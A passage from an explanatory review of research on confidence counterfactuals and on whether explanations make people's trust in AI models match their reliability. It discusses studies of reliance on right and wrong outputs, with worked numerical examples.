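Lucic and colleagues tested the explanations on 75 people from the company and the University of Amsterdam. Of the 44 who saw explanations, 84.1% correctly answered each of two questions about whether a forecast would have a large error, and 75.0% correctly answered a third about how to change the inputs to avoid one.

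The other 31 people saw no explanations and did not get these questions, because the questions had confused people without explanations in a pilot. The study therefore can't show how much the explanations improved performance. People who saw the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model makes large errors, but Lucic and colleagues recruited the two groups in separate rounds, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

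The 81.1% mostly shows that people could read the table. Each row gave the store's value next to the reasonable range, so participants could answer by checking whether the values lay inside. Used to judge forecasts in general, this check would often fail. All five values were outside their ranges for 48% of the forecasts with large errors, but also for 24% of the others. Among 1,000 forecasts, that is about 19 of the 40 with large errors and 230 of the other 960, so someone who distrusted every such forecast would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

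### Choosing a form for the question

None of these experiments identifies one best form for explaining confidence. They do suggest which form suits which question:

| Question | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the confidence 70% and not 40%? | one counterfactual, in a sentence or a table | the question already names the target |
| Which occupation gives the highest confidence? | a table or graph with every occupation | people look up the category they need |
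| How does the confidence change with pay? | a graph over the whole range | fewer people fail to see the trend |
| What if pay and overtime both change? | a table | each graph varies only one feature |
| How much could pay vary while the confidence stays below 40%? | an interval | a single point shows only where the range begins |

The recommendation for pay trends has the most direct support, which comes from the refusals in the study by Le and colleagues. However, the graph groups in that study did not score significantly higher overall. The recommendation for intervals is based on the question itself, since the only evidence comes from house prices.

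A designer often can't know which question a reader will ask, but one graph could answer several. The graph for the invented employee could have a dot at her actual daily rate of 300 dollars, another at the counterfactual rate of 522, and shading from 522 to 734, where the prediction changes. None of these studies tested this combination, and the extra marks might make the graph harder to read.

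## Does the trust they create match how reliable the model is?

In the study by Le and colleagues, people who saw explanations rated the model as more trustworthy than the control group did. The ratings don't show whether those people were right to trust it more. If a model makes many mistakes, a good explanation should lower people's trust in it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) distinguishes a user's trust in a model from the model's trustworthiness. A model is trustworthy if it can do what people count on it to do, such as predicting correctly. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

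Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and an accurate model, so this trust may never cause trouble. But it would stay the same if the model got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the model is accurate, this user has the right level of trust in it, but only by luck.

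To find out how much trust is warranted, Jacovi and Miller propose measuring people's trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. A table of counterfactuals with exact percentages could easily affect trust in the same way as a polished interface, in which case people would trust a bad model as much as a good one once it had been explained to them.

A model with low overall accuracy can still be useful if people know when to trust it. Jacovi and Miller describe a two-class model that is right only 50% of the time. Suppose an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of loan applicants and usually wrong about another. A loan officer can then tell when to believe it, although the model hasn't changed. Confidence scores should help in the same way, by separating the predictions that are probably right from the doubtful ones.

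### Why more trust can be worse

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person is right in 60% of the cases they decide alone. For each case, the person either accepts the model's output or decides alone.

| Behaviour | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Decided alone | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate trust | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 30 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
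| More trust | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 15 | 68 + 9 = 77 |
| More selective trust | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 20 | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| Accepting everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 80 |

Between the first row and the second, the share of outputs the person accepts rises from 70% to 85%, and the increase is the same for right and wrong outputs. They make three more correct decisions only because the model is more accurate than they are, and they would make even more by accepting every output.

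In the third row, the person accepts 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. Only this behaviour does better than the model alone. A trust questionnaire might not detect the difference between the second and third rows, because the person accepts a similar number of outputs in each (85 and 80).

With a worse model, more trust leads to fewer correct decisions. If the model were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, raising acceptance of its predictions from 70% to 85% would reduce the number of correct decisions from 46 to 43.

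A real experiment produced a result similar to the second row. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) discusses a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right only 51% of the time. Explanations made participants more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but their decisions still improved.

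### How to measure appropriate trust

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, criticises the usual method of asking participants to rate their trust and counting any increase as a success. Researchers usually can't tell whether participants should trust the model. Miller also cites an experiment in which people's stated trust didn't match what they did.

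Miller also co-wrote the study by Le and colleagues, which used a rating scale. It meets only some of the four requirements he sets out:

| Requirement | Meaning | Study by Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | participants do something with a measurable result | yes, they predicted the model's confidence for points |
| Risk | misplaced trust costs participants something, and they know it | partly, since they lost points for misjudging the model's confidence but not for trusting a wrong prediction |
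| Reliance | participants can choose whether to use the model | no |
| Manipulated trustworthiness | researchers vary how reliable the model is and measure trust at each level | no |

This is a problem for the trust ratings but not for the test of understanding, which doesn't need a choice about whether to rely on the model, or a second, worse model. The test of understanding can't replace a test of trust, though, because a manager could learn to predict exactly when a model will be 70% confident and when it will be 40% confident without learning how often it is right in either case.

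Miller describes experiments that would meet the requirements. For example, researchers can add random noise to one of two copies of a model, let participants get to know both, and then ask which copy should handle each new case. In another design, each participant gets to know one copy and then chooses whether to use it or solve each case alone. Participants choose without seeing the model's answer, so they have to rely on what they have learned about the model. A good explanation should make them use the better copy more and the worse copy less. Bonus payments or game points can give participants something to lose, although Miller warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from such small risks.

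Schmidt and Biessmann use another design, with one model and a set of cases with known answers. They measure how much a participant's answers reveal about the model's answers, then divide this by how much the participant's answers reveal about the true answers. In Miller's account, a ratio above 1 means too much trust, a ratio below 1 means too much distrust, and 1 is perfect. Miller objects that the ratio measures agreement instead of reliance.

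A more basic problem is that the ratio can be low just because someone rejects the model's mistakes. Suppose two classes are equally common and the model is right about 80% of the cases in each. A participant who gets every case right agrees with the model exactly when it is right, yet their ratio is 0.28, which counts as distrust. A participant who copies half of the model's mistakes and gets everything else right has a ratio of 1. Separate counts of the right and wrong outputs people accept are simpler and more informative.

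*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) recommends measuring how useful an explanation is instead of how much trust it creates, and warns that designing explanations to raise trust could inflate it artificially and mislead users. Miller would keep trust ratings alongside measures of reliance, because an explanation that people rely on but say they distrust would also be poorly designed.

### What confidence scores do on their own

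Zhang and colleagues measured reliance directly. They asked 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Each worker made a prediction, saw some information from a model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Workers earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

Half the workers saw the model's confidence as a frequency, for example that the model is right 8 times out of 10 on similar people. Confidence was the highest class probability, and Zhang and colleagues checked that it closely matched the model's accuracy. They picked equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so workers saw many cases that the model was unsure about.

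Workers who didn't see the confidence scores used the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the scores used it considerably more often when confidence was above 80%, and the relation between confidence and reliance was significant (p < 0.001). This relation held even for workers who had to decide whether to use the prediction without seeing it.

However, their final answers were no more accurate. The model was right in 75% of the cases and the workers alone in 65%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that better reliance didn't help because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people.

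Their data suggest an even stronger reason. The workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, even the lowest, so a worker with only the score to go by would have done best by always using the model's prediction. If the model has a 55% chance of being right and the worker has 52%, rejecting the prediction is a mistake. To rely on a model appropriately, people need to compare its confidence with their own chance of being right.

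Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most important feature, and telling these workers that they knew something the model didn't. This made no significant difference. But the second model was almost as accurate as the first (83% against 84% on ordinary test data), so knowing a person's marital status can't have helped much.

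A second experiment tested feature attribution. Nine workers saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, calculated with SHAP. They used the model's prediction about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, like workers who saw neither charts nor confidence scores. Nine people is a very small group, although confidence scores had a significant effect in a group of the same size.

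In theory, the chart contains the same information as the score, because the bars nearly cancel out when the model is unsure, but few people would add them up. Zhang and colleagues think workers may have looked only at the longest bars. If marital status was at the top, the explanation looked sensible whether or not the model was sure.

A confidence counterfactual avoids this problem because it includes the score, as in "The confidence would have been 40% instead of 70%", where the actual confidence is 70%. Tests of reliance, like tests of understanding, therefore need a group that sees only the score.

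Zhang and colleagues also mention a study more encouraging for counterfactuals, in which Dodge and colleagues had people judge how fair models were. Explanations that picked out the few features that could flip a prediction alerted people to an unfair model better than explanations that listed every feature's contribution.

### Counterfactuals and wrong outputs

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested counterfactual explanations with both right and wrong outputs, though the counterfactuals explained the prediction and not the confidence. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other body parts, for example by leaning the trunk.

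A neural network rated the same videos, and participants used it with two kinds of explanation. One version showed a chart of the three most important features, comparing the patient's stroke-affected side with the other side. The other version added counterfactuals in words. For instance, the network would have rated the patient's range of motion as limited instead of full if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow had been lower by certain amounts. Lee and Chew expected that thinking about how to change an output would make people examine it more critically.

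When the network was right, both versions helped participants do better. When it was wrong, both versions made them do worse than they did alone, but the counterfactuals did less damage. Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which takes account of both false alarms and missed cases:

| Group | Loss with wrong outputs, chart only | Loss with wrong outputs, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
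| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Laypeople | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |

Overall, the counterfactuals reduced reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with the chart, an effect that a trust rating can't measure. But this result comes from only 17 people, and even with counterfactuals, the laypeople would have done much better without the network's wrong outputs.

Participants gave the system an average trust score of 73.8 out of 100 with the chart and 45.2 with counterfactuals. The network was right in three of the eight cases, or 37.5%, so Lee and Chew conclude that the lower rating was closer to the system's performance.

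That comparison is weak because a trust score of 45 doesn't mean someone expects the system to be right 45% of the time. Participants may have given a lower rating because the counterfactuals were confusing or because they made the network's predictions look easy to change. The network had also done far better in testing, with average F1 scores of 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation, so the eight cases were unusually hard for it. If the counterfactuals lower trust by the same amount when the network is nearly always right, people will trust it too little. To rule this out, Lee and Chew would have needed to repeat the test with a more reliable network, as Miller's fourth requirement implies.

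Röber and colleagues report that some earlier studies found counterfactuals increase trust, while others could not confirm this. In their own experiment, people who were given interval counterfactuals relied more on the AI. The experiment didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so the extra reliance could have been good or bad.

A system could choose explanations to suit the user's current level of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this idea with explanations for and against an AI's answer. Showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low led users to reject fewer right answers. Showing counter-explanations only when trust was at least about 8 out of 10 led them to accept fewer wrong ones. Users' decisions became more accurate in almost all settings.

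Confidence counterfactuals would suit a system that adjusts its explanations to how much the user trusts the model. It could show a manager who trusts a personnel model too much how small a change would make the model's confidence low. It could show a manager who trusts the model too little how much would have to change before the prediction flipped. But the system would still need a way to measure how reliable the model is.

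### Explaining the uncertainty

Two experiments from 2026 explained a model's uncertainty to people and recorded how they responded to right and wrong outputs. Neither used counterfactuals.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system based on a language model with 208 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims, each with the system's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open. For each claim, they then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

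One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted and described how each had raised or lowered the system's certainty. The third group saw only the verdict and the percentage, a comparison group that the study by Le and colleagues lacked. The method that produced the uncertainty explanations is also called CLUE, but it is unrelated to the image method of Antorán and colleagues.

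| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

All three groups were much more likely to use a right verdict than a wrong one, but the explanations made no significant difference. The group with explanations of the uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts, as Warren and colleagues had hoped, but it also used the fewest right ones. With about 70 people per group, each shown four wrong verdicts, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

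Participants probably relied largely on the documents. They said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else. People without explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups), so the explanations may have saved people some reading without making their decisions worse. In most uses of a classifier, such as predicting which employees will leave, no document gives the answer, so explanations might help or harm decisions more.

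Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare percentage, although neither made them significantly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. This is another reason not to judge explanations by ratings. Warren and colleagues also report that people who trusted the system more followed it more (r = 0.425), but that the correlation was negative within each of the three groups. These results can hardly both be true, since the groups didn't differ significantly in trust or reliance, so the experiment's figures on trust are hard to use.

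Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the paper, so its report of the same experiment is not independent evidence.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) explains uncertainty with feature attribution. The system compresses and reconstructs an input, then measures the reconstruction error for each feature. The uncertainty score is the sum of these errors, each weighted by the feature's importance to the prediction. The explanation shows how much each feature contributed to that score.

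In one example, the model wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man had lung cancer. Just over half of the uncertainty came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist said that a yes or no was not enough and that doctors would need to know how much the man smoked. A counterfactual about a non-smoker might not have led anyone to notice this, because it only compares the two values the feature can take.

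Wang and colleagues also asked five medical experts to judge nine predictions about images of blood cells. The experts saw each prediction with its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with it. They then saw a highlighted image that explained the uncertainty, and said whether it raised or lowered their confidence in the prediction.

Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to these, even after seeing the uncertainty score. The explanations then tended to raise the experts' confidence in the right predictions and lower it in the wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores.

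Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved calibrated trust, but the choice of questions made that result easier to get. All the high-uncertainty predictions in the survey were wrong, so an expert who lost confidence whenever the model was uncertain would have looked perfectly calibrated on them. The survey therefore couldn't show whether experts would distrust uncertain predictions that were right. The experts also reported only how their confidence changed and did not decide again whether to accept the prediction.

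### When the score misleads

Three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so in half of the 30 responses the score suggested that the model was right. The 12 accepted errors therefore don't show that experts ignore the scores. The explanations were also less helpful for these three predictions. In four of the 15 responses to these predictions, experts became more confident in the wrong prediction. They said that the explanation matched their own doubts, which Wang and colleagues treat as reassuring. But an expert who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis is more likely to act on it, whatever the reason.

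People can also follow a certainty score that is unrelated to whether the verdict is right. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that half of the high-certainty verdicts and half of the low-certainty ones were right, but participants couldn't know this. They used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

People can make more mistakes with an overconfident model than with no model. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time without help accepts a model's prediction when its confidence is 90% and decides alone otherwise. Out of 100 cases, the model's confidence is 90% in 50 and 60% in the other 50. If the model is calibrated, 45 of the first 50 predictions are right and the person gets 35 of the other cases right, for a total of 80. If only 30 of the first 50 predictions are right, the total is 65, which is less than the 70 the person would get right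 without the model.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on well-calibrated scores. Confidence counterfactuals do too. If the model is overconfident, a precise answer to "why 70% and not 40%?" may make its 70% look well founded.

Even a well-calibrated score can lead people to trust a model too little if it is a margin of confidence. A margin of 40% means a 70% chance of being right. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone should accept the model's prediction, but will reject it if they read the 40% as the chance of being right. Over 100 such cases, they would make 60 correct decisions instead of 70. The frequencies that Zhang and colleagues used avoid this misreading, and a confidence counterfactual could use them too: "The model would be right 7 times out of 10 instead of 8.5 if the daily rate were 522 dollars." That statement is true only if the model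 is calibrated for both the original case and the changed one.

### The missing test

It is unknown whether confidence counterfactuals make people's trust better match how reliable the model is. Neither Antorán and colleagues nor Le and colleagues measured whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Lee and Chew, Warren and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues examined how people respond to right and wrong outputs or to high and low confidence, but didn't use confidence counterfactuals.

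An experiment combining parts of these studies could test whether counterfactuals help people trust a model as much as its reliability warrants. Participants would make a prediction, see the model's confidence with or without a counterfactual, and then choose between their own prediction and the model's, with money at stake. Some would work with a calibrated model and others with an overconfident one. Counterfactuals would be helping if people who saw them accepted more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the confidence, and if they relied less on the overconfident model.

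The task would matter as much as the explanations. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model was better than people at every confidence level, so people could not have made better decisions than the model even by paying perfect attention to the scores. To improve on the model, participants need useful information that it lacks. For example, a manager may have heard that an employee is about to move to another city, and a low confidence score would be a good reason to use that knowledge.
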